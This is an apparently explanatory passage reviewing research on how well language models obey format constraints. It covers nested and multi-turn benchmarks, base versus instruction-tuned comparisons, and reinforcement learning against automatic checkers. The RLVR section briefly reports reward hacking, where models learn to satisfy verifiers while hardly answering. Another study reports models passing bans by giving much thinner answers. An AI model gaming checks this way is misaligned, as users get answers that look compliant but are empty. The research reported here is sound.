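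One likely reason compliance falls as instructions are added is that the constraints conflict. In Eliav's test, every required word had to fit into an essay of limited length. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, conclude that growing tension and conflict between instructions is an important cause of the decline. Purpura and colleagues found that, for nearly all the models they tested, replies that used the required keywords were less likely to meet a readability target, presumably because business keywords tend to be long.

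Another cause of Gemini 3.5 Flash's decline was that many of its replies contained no essay when Eliav wrote 40 or more rules as prose or a table. Those replies contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules.

A constraint's position in the list also matters, but the effect differs between models. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed earlier constraints more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. Putting the most important rule first therefore won't reliably help across models. Nearly all the models met a smaller share of their constraints once the list had more than 15.

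### Constraints on one part of the output

The constraints so far mostly apply to the whole reply, but developers often want different rules for different parts of it. Mao and Chen give the example of a news brief written as a JSON object with a headline and a list of bullets. The headline must contain "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and the list must have three items of at most 15 words each. A checker for the whole reply would accept "policy" anywhere in it, so IFHierBench extracts the headline and checks for the word there.

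The benchmark has 600 prompts, 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0 the constraints apply to the reply as a whole, and each further level puts constraints on a part inside another part. The share of replies that met every constraint was:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
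| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The top two models ran with high thinking effort, while Gemma and Qwen ran in compressed form on a single graphics card, so the table doesn't compare the models under equal conditions.

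Scores fell most at the first level of nesting, by between 37 and 53 points for every model. Mao and Chen suggest this is because training data contains mostly flat lists of constraints. That may be true, but the overall averages imply that deeper prompts also contain more constraints, so the fall isn't due to nesting alone. GPT-5.5 met 59.8% of individual constraints at depth 1 and 66.9% at depth 3. Its score still fell between those depths, probably because it had more constraints to satisfy rather than because they were nested more deeply.

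Many failures seem to start with the outer structure. If the checker can't find a container such as the headline, every constraint on it fails too. This would explain why GPT-5.5 passed at least 82% on each of the five hardest constraint types but only 65.3% of constraints overall. The rates by type probably leave out constraints whose container was missing. The effect is stronger in Gemini 3 Flash, which met only 7.9% of individual constraints at depth 3. That rate is hard to explain unless whole branches failed together. A developer with a nested format should check the container before trying to improve its contents.

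Some nesting is normal in real applications. Of the 606 prompt templates in Mao and Chen's collection that required a structured format, 411 had at least one nested part. But only 25 had a depth of 3 or more, so the first two columns of the table matter most in practice.

Ren and colleagues found that making one instruction refer to a smaller unit, such as a letter in a word in a sentence, typically reduced accuracy more than adding another simple instruction did. This was true for both o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

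### Later turns in a conversation

A constraint from the first message of a conversation may still apply ten messages later, after the user has added others and changed the subject. EvolIF has 150 conversations of this kind. A program chooses the topics and constraints, and a language model turns them into messages in the style of a particular user. To imitate a user losing patience, the test ends a conversation once the model being tested has broken at least one constraint in each of three consecutive turns.

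GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every constraint in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4 turns and met every constraint in 11.4. The other eight models lasted between 7.9 and 11.8 turns, and Llama 4 Maverick had 3.9 compliant turns.

The number of surviving conversations fell most steeply around turns 4–5 and 11–12. Jia and colleagues interpret these as points where the accumulated constraints become too complex for the models. A simpler explanation for at least part of the first drop is that no conversation can end before its third turn, so conversations in which the model fails from the start all end at about the same time. A falling survival curve also doesn't prove that accuracy gets worse, because a model that sometimes fails will eventually fail three times in a row even if its accuracy never declines.

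The results do show that failures come in runs. If a model fails each turn independently with probability q, the average number of turns before three failures in a row is:

(1 − q³) / ((1 − q) × q³)

Conversations ended after three failed turns in a row. GPT-5 failed 27.1% of its turns, so its conversations would have lasted about 68 turns if failures were independent, but they lasted 19. After a failed turn, GPT-5 complied fully in the next one only 29.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% of all turns, and no other model recovered more often. The stopping rule lowers the recovery figure somewhat because it makes conversations end on a run of failures.

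A probable cause is that constraints apply until the user changes them. A model that can't use "harbour" exactly four times in one reply will probably fail again in the next. The simulated user also follows a script and doesn't point out mistakes. A real user could, but these results don't show how much that would help.

### Constraints that go against habit

Models break some constraints that require no counting or planning. For example, chat models use bullet points so often that they may include them even when told not to, although leaving them out should be about as easy as leaving out a forbidden word.

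*Inverse IFEval* measures the strength of such habits with eight kinds of instruction, in 506 English questions and the same number in Chinese. One asks for varied advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Language models judged the replies, using a different judge for each kind of instruction, and agreed with experts 98% of the time after the researchers had tuned the judging prompts. Scores in English on four of the eight kinds included:

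| Model | Code without comments | Unconventional formatting | Deliberate flaws in the text | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 83.7% | 72.7% | 83.7% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 56.6% | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 80.1% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9% | 44.8% | 45.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 79.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 58.4% |
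| Qwen3 235B, non-thinking | 85.4% | 21.7% | 35.7% | 21.9% |

Habit is a good explanation for the low formatting scores, because a ban on lists is easy to obey one token at a time. The evidence is limited, since only 41 of the English questions are about formatting. Some habits are also weaker than others. All six models usually omitted comments from code when asked, perhaps because programmers often ask for this.

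Thinking seems to help a model override a habit. The thinking version of Qwen3 235B scored 36 points higher than the non-thinking version on both the formatting and wrong-answer tasks, but slightly lower on the code-comment task. An ordinary benchmark can miss a model's difficulty in overriding habits. The non-thinking version ranked fifth among the models compared on IFEval, but at least eight places lower on *Inverse IFEval*.

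Compliance with the same format constraint also varies between models. When Purpura and colleagues asked for body text written as lists with only dashes as bullets, Llama 3.3 70B complied 98.6% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42.2% and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 7.0%. The DeepSeek model could follow other format rules, since it produced the required JSON in 97.2% of cases. A developer who needs dashes could probably get better results by accepting any bullet character and replacing it with a dash afterwards.

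## Does instruction tuning improve obedience to format constraints?

Instruction tuning makes a model much more likely to give a usable answer when the prompt contains only a request. It is less clear whether tuning makes the model better at obeying a particular format. In the few direct comparisons with base models, tuned models did much better on some formats and hardly any better on others. They sometimes obeyed a constraint only by leaving out much of the answer.

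### Why a fair test is difficult

It is hard to compare how often a base model and its tuned version get the format right by giving both the same bare request. The base model may continue with another request, which tells us little about whether it can produce the format. Researchers therefore usually put worked examples in the base model's prompt (few-shot prompting) and give the tuned model only the instruction (zero-shot prompting). The base model can then copy the format from the examples without using the instruction, as in Ansari's random-number test.

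The prompt can greatly change how base and tuned models compare. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested both kinds of model on maths problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On school maths without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved about 33 percentage points more problems than the tuned version. With eight examples in the prompt, its lead was 4 points. The base models used a different sampling method, which starts each attempt with a different token, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

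The grader matters too, because a maths test can easily become partly a test of format. On harder problems with answers in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another.

Most comparisons also use finished chat models, so they measure the combined effect of all post-training. Only researchers who train their own models can isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

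A model may satisfy a constraint by coincidence. For example, one that always writes bullet points will pass every prompt that asks for them. To avoid this, *ReFormBench* (2026) records how each model formats its answer to a question without any constraint, then tests it on constraints that require a different format.

### Learning what an answer looks like

Early evidence suggests that much of what models gained from instruction tuning was knowledge of what an answer should look like. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Some were classification tasks, where every correct answer is one of a few labels, such as "yes" or "no", so the researchers could measure how often the model chose a valid label separately from how often it chose the right one.

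With one training example per task, the share of valid labels rose from 27% to 97%. The share of correct answers rose from 12.8% to 43%, but picking a valid label at random would have scored 42.6%.

About 47% of the valid labels were correct before tuning (12.8/27), compared with about 44% afterwards (43/97). The comparison is rough because the untuned model may have produced valid labels mainly on easier tasks, but it also suggests that nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from producing valid labels more often.

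Kung and Peng also removed the meaning from the training instructions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of possible labels, and for most other tasks they deleted the description. Models trained this way did almost as well as models trained on the full instructions. Worked examples with wrong answers were nearly as good as correct ones when each task had at most 50 training examples.

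These results don't show that tuned models ignore instructions in general. With 200 training examples per task, the model got 52% of the classification answers right, which is clearly better than guessing. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on more varied instructions, did use the task description on tasks that required free text. When the researchers removed the description from its prompt, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

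A format failure can also hide a model's ability. T0, another early tuned model, got only 34.0% of the classification answers right, worse than guessing, because just 65% of its replies were valid labels. When Kung and Peng used constrained decoding to allow only valid labels, its score rose to 51.3%.

Hewitt and colleagues then showed how little training it takes to make a base model answer requests. They trained Llama-2-7B on a single narrow kind of text, then had a language model compare its replies to ordinary requests with those of a normally tuned version (50% would mean that the two were equally good):

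| Training | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| School maths solutions | 23.7% |
| Varied responses without their instructions | 43.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems wrote a normal explanation rather than verse. Three handwritten rules also raised the base model's score to 24.4% without any training. The rules gradually increased the probability of ending the reply, changed the probabilities of 15 tokens and penalised repetition.

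Llama-2 may have seen instruction data in pretraining, but this probably isn't the main reason for its results, because they were similar for an OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately included any such data.

Hewitt and colleagues measured which replies a judge preferred, not whether they satisfied a constraint, so the results don't show that narrow training teaches obedience to formats. Some examples show that even a small amount of tuning can leave a model with formatting habits that nobody asked for. The model trained on recipes began its answer about state names with a hyphen, as it would a list of ingredients. The model trained on school maths tended to end unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how results were marked in its training solutions.

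### Flat and nested lists

The most recent direct comparison uses *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists. Some questions call for a flat list, such as song names, and others for a nested list, such as awards with the recipient and result under each. A program scores format by checking whether the reply is the right kind of list and has at least three items, not whether the items are true.

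The base models saw worked examples, while the tuned models saw only an instruction describing the format. The results for two Qwen models were:

| Model | Version | Overall | Flat lists | Nested lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Base, with examples | 55.9 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| | Tuned | 62.0 | 65.5 | 56.8 |
| | Tuned, thinking mode | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Base, with examples | 52.0 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
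| | Tuned | 51.7 | 37.0 | 73.2 |
| | Tuned, thinking mode | 90.1 | 89.6 | 91.0 |

Without thinking mode, tuning seems to have helped the smaller model a little and the larger one not at all. But the larger model changed in two big ways that its overall score doesn't show. It got much better at nested lists and worse at flat ones, probably because tuning gave it a habit of adding details under each item. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran noticed the same habit in many tuned models. Qwen 3 Next 80B was an extreme case, scoring 85.1 on nested lists and 7.8 on flat ones.

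The kinds of error also changed. The researchers sorted every reply into one of five groups:

| Model | Version | Fully correct | Flat and nested items mixed | Fewer than three items | Wrong kind of list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 43.6% | 15.6% | 3.6% | 23.3% | 13.9% |
| | Tuned | 53.9% | 0.7% | 29.0% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Base | 37.7% | 34.0% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 1.6% |
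| | Tuned | 55.4% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 19.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Base | 42.5% | 18.6% | 10.2% | 23.0% | 5.8% |
| | Tuned | 49.8% | 3.5% | 20.2% | 26.0% | 0.6% |

Tuned models were much more consistent within a list, but they more often wrote too few items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning makes models more cautious. If so, some of these short lists may be reasonable, even though the benchmark counts them as failures. For example, a model that knows only two of the songs can't meet the three-item minimum without inventing one.

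The second table makes tuning look better than the first does. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the share of fully correct replies rose from 42.5% to 49.8% with tuning, though its format score didn't improve. The difference seems to come from mixed lists. For both Qwen models, the format score exceeds the fully correct share by a little over half the share of mixed lists, so a mixed list apparently earned about half credit. Base models wrote many more mixed lists, so they gained more from this partial credit. The fully correct share is the better measure for software that needs every item to have the same structure, and tuning raised it by 7 to 18 points for all three models.

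Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the training stage, despite their claim, because the prompts also differed. The examples in the base models' prompts probably raised their format scores, so the benefit of tuning for a user who gives no examples could be considerably larger than the measured difference. Testing the tuned models with the same examples would have helped to separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompts.

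Thinking mode made a much bigger difference than tuning did. It uses the same trained weights, so the tuned models must have been able to produce the right kind of list in many cases where they hadn't. Some of these failures may also come from misreading the question, since the model has to infer from it whether the list should be flat or nested.

### Numbers, letters and Roman numerals

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler test because the answer is a single label. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same questions with the options labelled 1 to 4, A to D or I to IV. The prompt told the model to pick the correct option and respond with only the number, letter or Roman numeral. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the correct label exactly.

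The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. The researchers also used MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, to measure how often replies were valid labels, whether right or wrong:

| Labels | Correct on MMLU | Valid labels on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 63.06% | 98.8% |
| Letters | 42.16% | 51.2% |
| Roman numerals | 32.62% | 44.1% |

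Changing the labels doesn't change the knowledge a question requires, so the lower scores must come largely from the form of the reply. Models often answered with a number after being told to use a letter. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 3B gave a valid letter only 7.1% of the time, but gave a letter or a number 96.9% of the time.

The instruction did affect the models' answers. When Lim and Lim removed it from the MMLU prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell by 33 points with letter labels and 42 with Roman numerals, but only 1 with numbers. The instruction evidently helped a lot with labels that the model wouldn't have used by default.

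In another test, Lim and Lim left the options blank, so a model could only guess. Guessing among the four valid labels would score 25% on average. Models scored 23.3% when the labels were numbers, but 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim conclude that the models can't follow even this simple instruction. That may be too harsh, because a model that sensibly pointed out the blank options would be marked wrong.

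To find out whether tuning causes or reduces the problem, Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro. Here neither version saw worked examples. Tuning changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | +0.8 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +4.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +1.0 | +13.9 | +30.3 |
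| Llama 8B | +8.1 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.1 | +8.0 | +6.8 |

The column for numbers works as a rough control because models nearly always use numbers correctly. A model that improves with letters and Roman numerals but not with numbers has probably become better at using the requested label rather than at answering the questions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Mistral show this pattern. Llama and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved most with numbers, so there is little sign that they became better at following the format constraint.

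With three worked examples in both prompts, Mistral's advantage disappeared, while tuned Llama now beat its base version by 13.6 points with letters and 10.0 with Roman numerals but lost by 9.2 with numbers. Across both kinds of prompt, tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between the best and worst labels in only five. Lim and Lim conclude that the preference for numbers comes from pretraining and that tuning doesn't reliably remove it. The results are consistent with this, though they cover only five models.

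The absolute scores deserve less weight. Exact matching marks replies such as "A." or "A. Bladder" as wrong, though most people would accept them. A similar problem may explain why the two Phi-3 models scored almost zero on MMLU with letters but about 64% with numbers. The researchers also compressed every model to 4 bits per weight, which can lower performance, so that it would fit on one graphics card, and they tested the largest models on only 5% of the questions. All the models are open and none is newer than early 2025, so current models may do much better on the same prompts.

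Examples also helped some tuned models far more than average. Across all 20 models, three examples raised the share of valid letters from 51.2% to 58.2%, which wasn't a statistically significant change. But Llama 3.1 8B went from 15.0% to 79.1%. Adding a few examples is therefore worth trying when a model keeps using the wrong label.

### What happens when the format changes

A company might tune a model on thousands of meeting summaries that all follow the same instruction, then find that a user wants a different layout. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TCIA*, a method for generating varied training instructions, tested this at the video-meeting company Zoom. They tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on an internal task. One copy saw the same instruction every time, and two others saw about 2,000 variations. WizardLM is an older method of generating variations, which tends to drift away from the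 original task. The researchers then added one new constraint at a time:

| New constraint | One fixed instruction | Variations from WizardLM | Variations from TCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numbered list | 0.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| At most five bullet points | 29.4% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| Output grouped by entity | 42.6% | 64.9% | 82.7% |

The model trained on one instruction never switched to a numbered list, which is one of the easiest format constraints. Its training also included Tulu 3's large public set of varied instructions, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep it flexible on this task.

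The damage seems to have been mostly confined to one task. The same model scored 67.8 on IFEval, compared with 69.0 for the TCIA model and 72.8 for a model tuned only on the public data, so it could still follow many format constraints on other requests. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that their maths-trained model kept the training format on similar problems and mostly abandoned it elsewhere. A general benchmark can therefore miss a serious failure on the one task a company cares about.

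The pass rates come from a single task, and Ma and colleagues don't disclose its data or prompts. The rates measure only compliance, not output quality. Despite these limits, a drop to zero on such an easy constraint is hard to dismiss.

Putting format instructions in the training data seems to help more generally. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) further trained two already tuned Llama models on questions about images. They built two sets of 5,000 examples from the same images, one with format instructions from IFEval and one without. They also made text-only versions with captions in place of the images.

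The test used classification tasks with labels defined in the prompt. Some labels were meaningless words, and others reversed the usual meaning, so that a positive film review had to be labeled "negative". A model could do well only by following the prompt. Further training generally made the models worse at this, but those trained with format instructions tended to do better than those trained without them, even though about 17% of the answers in a sample of the image data broke their own format instructions. For Llama 2, the only training that didn't lower the score was text-only training with format instructions.

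The amount of data may also matter. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared several methods of choosing a smaller, better training set. The chosen sets improved knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave the best IFEval score in all four settings, probably because a larger set covers more kinds of constraint. A developer who filters data only for answer quality could remove the examples that teach format.

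### Obeying a ban but saying less

A model can also satisfy a constraint and give a much worse answer. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, adding a small restriction to each, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models obeyed most of these bans more than 90% of the time. A benchmark such as IFEval would count the replies that obeyed as successes.

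The researchers then showed a language-model judge the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and had it rate how thoroughly each covered the subject. All seven tuned models scored lower when restricted, with drops ranging from 17.4% for Mistral 7B to 48.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger models weren't exempt, since Llama 3.3 70B dropped 34.7%, compared with 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, so the researchers also split some of the unrestricted answers into separate factual claims and checked how many also appeared in the restricted answers. On average, only 49.8% did. When bullet points were banned, answers were 89% as long but included only 58% of the claims, though a second unrestricted answer might also omit some of the original claims. Ten people who rated the answers without knowing which were restricted also found large losses.

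The judge mostly missed the problem when it rated each answer separately, because the short answers looked fine. The average score for Llama 3.1 8B fell by only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when the judge saw both answers side by side.

The models could often do better in two steps. The researchers had three models answer freely, then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". This raised the length from 49% to 96% of the unrestricted answer for Llama, from 52% to 91% for Mistral, and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. The test measured length rather than content, but it suggests that the models often gave a short answer when they could have written a longer one within the rules.

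Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also predicted reply length from the models' internal activations just before the reply began. A simple predictor explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length for tuned models and none for base models. The researchers take this as evidence that tuned models plan a short answer in advance. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two thirds of the prompts contained a ban, which a predictor can easily detect. If bans make replies much shorter, detecting the ban is enough to predict the length, whether or not the model has planned anything.

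To find out whether tuning caused the loss, the researchers repeated the main test with three base models:

| Model | Base: change in thoroughness | Base: unrestricted answer preferred | Tuned: change in thoroughness | Tuned: unrestricted answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | 55% | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | 59% | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | 45% | −48.1% | 99.7% |

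The base models lost less in every case, and Qwen's base model improved. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes a model's helpfulness depend on a few familiar answer templates, which a small ban can disrupt.

The base models' scores may have dropped less partly because they started lower. Their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. A base model's score also wouldn't drop if it ignored the ban. Even with restrictions, the tuned Llama and Mistral models scored higher than their base versions. Qwen's result is more worrying, with restricted answers scoring 6.2 before tuning and 4.7 after, although these scores aren't strictly comparable because the judge never saw the two sets of answers side by side.

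The study also can't show that instruction tuning alone caused the loss, since the tuned models were finished chat models. The loss matters in practice whichever training stage caused it. Developers often tell a model to omit greetings such as "Certainly!" so that software can use the reply directly, and that instruction cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113. When the answer needs to be detailed, it may be safer to let the model write the greeting and have the software remove it.

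### Which kinds of obedience improve

Taken together, these studies suggest that tuning helps most with formats that the model has practised, and when the prompt contains no examples:

| Kind of obedience | Effect of tuning | Prompts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an answer in a recognisable form | Large improvement, even after very little training | The same for base and tuned models |
| Using one consistent list structure | Clear improvement | Examples for base models only |
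| Choosing between a flat and a nested list | Mixed without thinking mode | Examples for base models only |
| Using a less familiar answer label | Improvement in some models | The same for both, with and without examples |
| Changing the format of a task always trained in one format | Poor unless the training instructions vary | Tuned models only |
| Keeping a full answer under a small ban | Larger losses than in base models | The same bans for both |

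Instruction tuning probably helps users who give no examples more than the ListQA scores imply, because the base models in that test were given examples. With good examples, a base model can produce many simple formats about as reliably as a tuned one, though the tuned model is usually better at the task itself.

Lim and Lim come closest to a fair test, since they compared both versions of each model with and without examples. But they tested only five older models, with answers of a single label. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for current models with longer outputs such as JSON, so the size of the improvement there is unknown.

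## Training against automatic checkers

Instruction tuning helps most with formats that a model has practised. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model practise any constraint that a verifier can check. This can make the model follow constraints much more reliably, but the model can also learn to satisfy them while hardly answering the request.

### From constraint to reward

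Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also trained models on constraints of this kind. Their training repeats these steps:

1. A program takes a request from a public instruction-tuning dataset and adds one or more constraints, avoiding combinations that it knows to conflict.
2. The model writes 16 responses to the combined prompt.
3. The verifiers check every response against every constraint.
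4. The program turns the results into one reward for each response.
5. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. If a prompt has n constraints, the reward for a response is:

R = Σᵢ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint i (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that let some constraints count more than others. If every multiplier is 1 and every weight is 1/n, R is the share of constraints the response satisfies. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses this simpler form.

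Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of meeting notes that has at most 60 words, contains no commas, and includes the word "budget". A 50-word response that has no commas but leaves out the word "budget" meets two of the three constraints, so its reward is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Ettinger and colleagues used a stricter rule for Olmo 3, in which a response gets 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise, so this response would get 0.

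The effect of a reward depends on the rest of the group. With four responses to this prompt, the two rules would give:

| Constraints met | Share rule: reward | Difference from average | All-or-nothing rule: reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.33 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.25 |

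Under the share rule, training would neither encourage nor discourage the responses that meet two constraints, but the all-or-nothing rule would discourage them. The all-or-nothing rule is closer to what software needs, but it gives no guidance when every response breaks at least one constraint, because they all get a reward of 0. Ettinger and colleagues discard these groups of responses and sample other prompts instead.

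### Scores after each stage

Pyatkin and colleagues report scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after each stage of its training. The table includes AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges replies to ordinary requests:

| Training so far | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| + preference tuning (DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
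| + Tulu 3's own RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO model + RLVR on constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The last row shows an alternative to the third stage that also starts from the preference-tuned model. (The paper's introduction gives that row's IFBench score as 45.9, but the results tables give 44.6.) Training on constraints alone raised the IFEval score by 11 points and the IFBench score by 19, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.

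The gain on IFEval comes partly from practice, because the training included all 25 of that benchmark's constraint types. The gain on IFBench is better evidence of a general skill, since Pyatkin and colleagues wrote a separate list of 29 constraint types for training. But the two lists overlap somewhat. Both include placing a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence, and both have similar tasks involving palindromes and copying part of the prompt. Some of the 19-point gain on IFBench may therefore also come from practice.

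The improvement on IFBench varied widely by type of constraint. The pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1% for constraints on individual words, from 35.2% to 64.3% for format constraints, and from 13.3% to 36.7% for sentence constraints. Counting constraints improved much less, from 45.3% to 53.1%.

Ettinger and colleagues provide the same kind of record for Olmo 3, which comes in a version that thinks before answering and an "Instruct" version that doesn't:

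| Model | Test | Instruction tuning | + DPO | + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Think 32B | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
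| Instruct 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

RLVR raised IFEval and IFBench scores in every row, but preference tuning lowered both scores for both thinking models, although Ettinger and colleagues write that precise instruction following improves across the stages. Some of these drops are small, given that IFEval scores typically vary by about 0.9 points between runs of the same model. Another table in the paper also gives the larger thinking model an IFEval score of 82.3 after DPO, instead of 80.6. Still, preference tuning clearly made the models' replies more appealing to a judge without making the thinking models follow instructions better.

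The developers later extended the larger thinking model's RLVR from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its IFEval score rose to 93.8 and its IFBench score to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell another 5 points to 69.1. When the developers ran out of computing time, they had seen no sign that overall performance had levelled off, and the IFBench score may still have been rising.

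RLVR raised the thinking models' IFBench scores by about 13 points at both sizes, compared with about 3 for the Instruct models. One possible reason is that a thinking model can learn to count words or check a draft before answering. But the two versions also differed in their training prompts and maximum response length, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Which training choices matter

Pyatkin and colleagues varied their recipe one part at a time and found that putting several constraints in each prompt worked better than using one. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt even beat training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. A likely reason is that a model must attend to every item to satisfy a long list, but can often satisfy a single easy constraint without attending to it.

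They also kept their 29 new constraint types fixed and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores changed much less. Removing the whole length or keyword category lowered IFEval scores most. Removing the capital letter or formatting category hardly mattered, and the model still scored 89.65. It had probably either learned those rules earlier or picked them up from related ones.

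The range of numbers used in training constraints also affects how well a model follows them. For a rule such as "at most N sentences", one version of the training used values of N from 20 to 40, while the test used values from 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range like this consistently did worse than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did at least as well as those trained on the test's own range, and often better. A developer who needs replies of at most 50 words should therefore not train only on limits of several hundred.

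In a multi-turn version of the tests, each conversation contained an ordinary reply followed by a request to rewrite it under a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on single-turn IFBench prompts after single-turn training, 34.7 after multi-turn training and 54.8 after training on a mixture of both. The mixture also gave the best multi-turn IFBench score, 72.9.

RLVR can start from a base model, without any instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 92.2 and 44.6 for the Tulu model built on the same base. The models that started from a base reasoned before answering and were allowed longer responses, which could explain their better IFBench scores. A model can evidently follow constraints very well and still be nearly useless as an assistant. A Qwen base model trained this way scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval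 and 15.3% on school maths problems.

### DPO or reinforcement learning?

A developer with a set of verifiers doesn't have to use reinforcement learning. The verifiers can also sort responses into good and bad ones for preference tuning. To compare the methods, Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five models and paired one that satisfied every constraint with one that broke at least one. They then used the same prompts for DPO and GRPO, starting from two stages of Tulu 3:

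| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, then DPO | More DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

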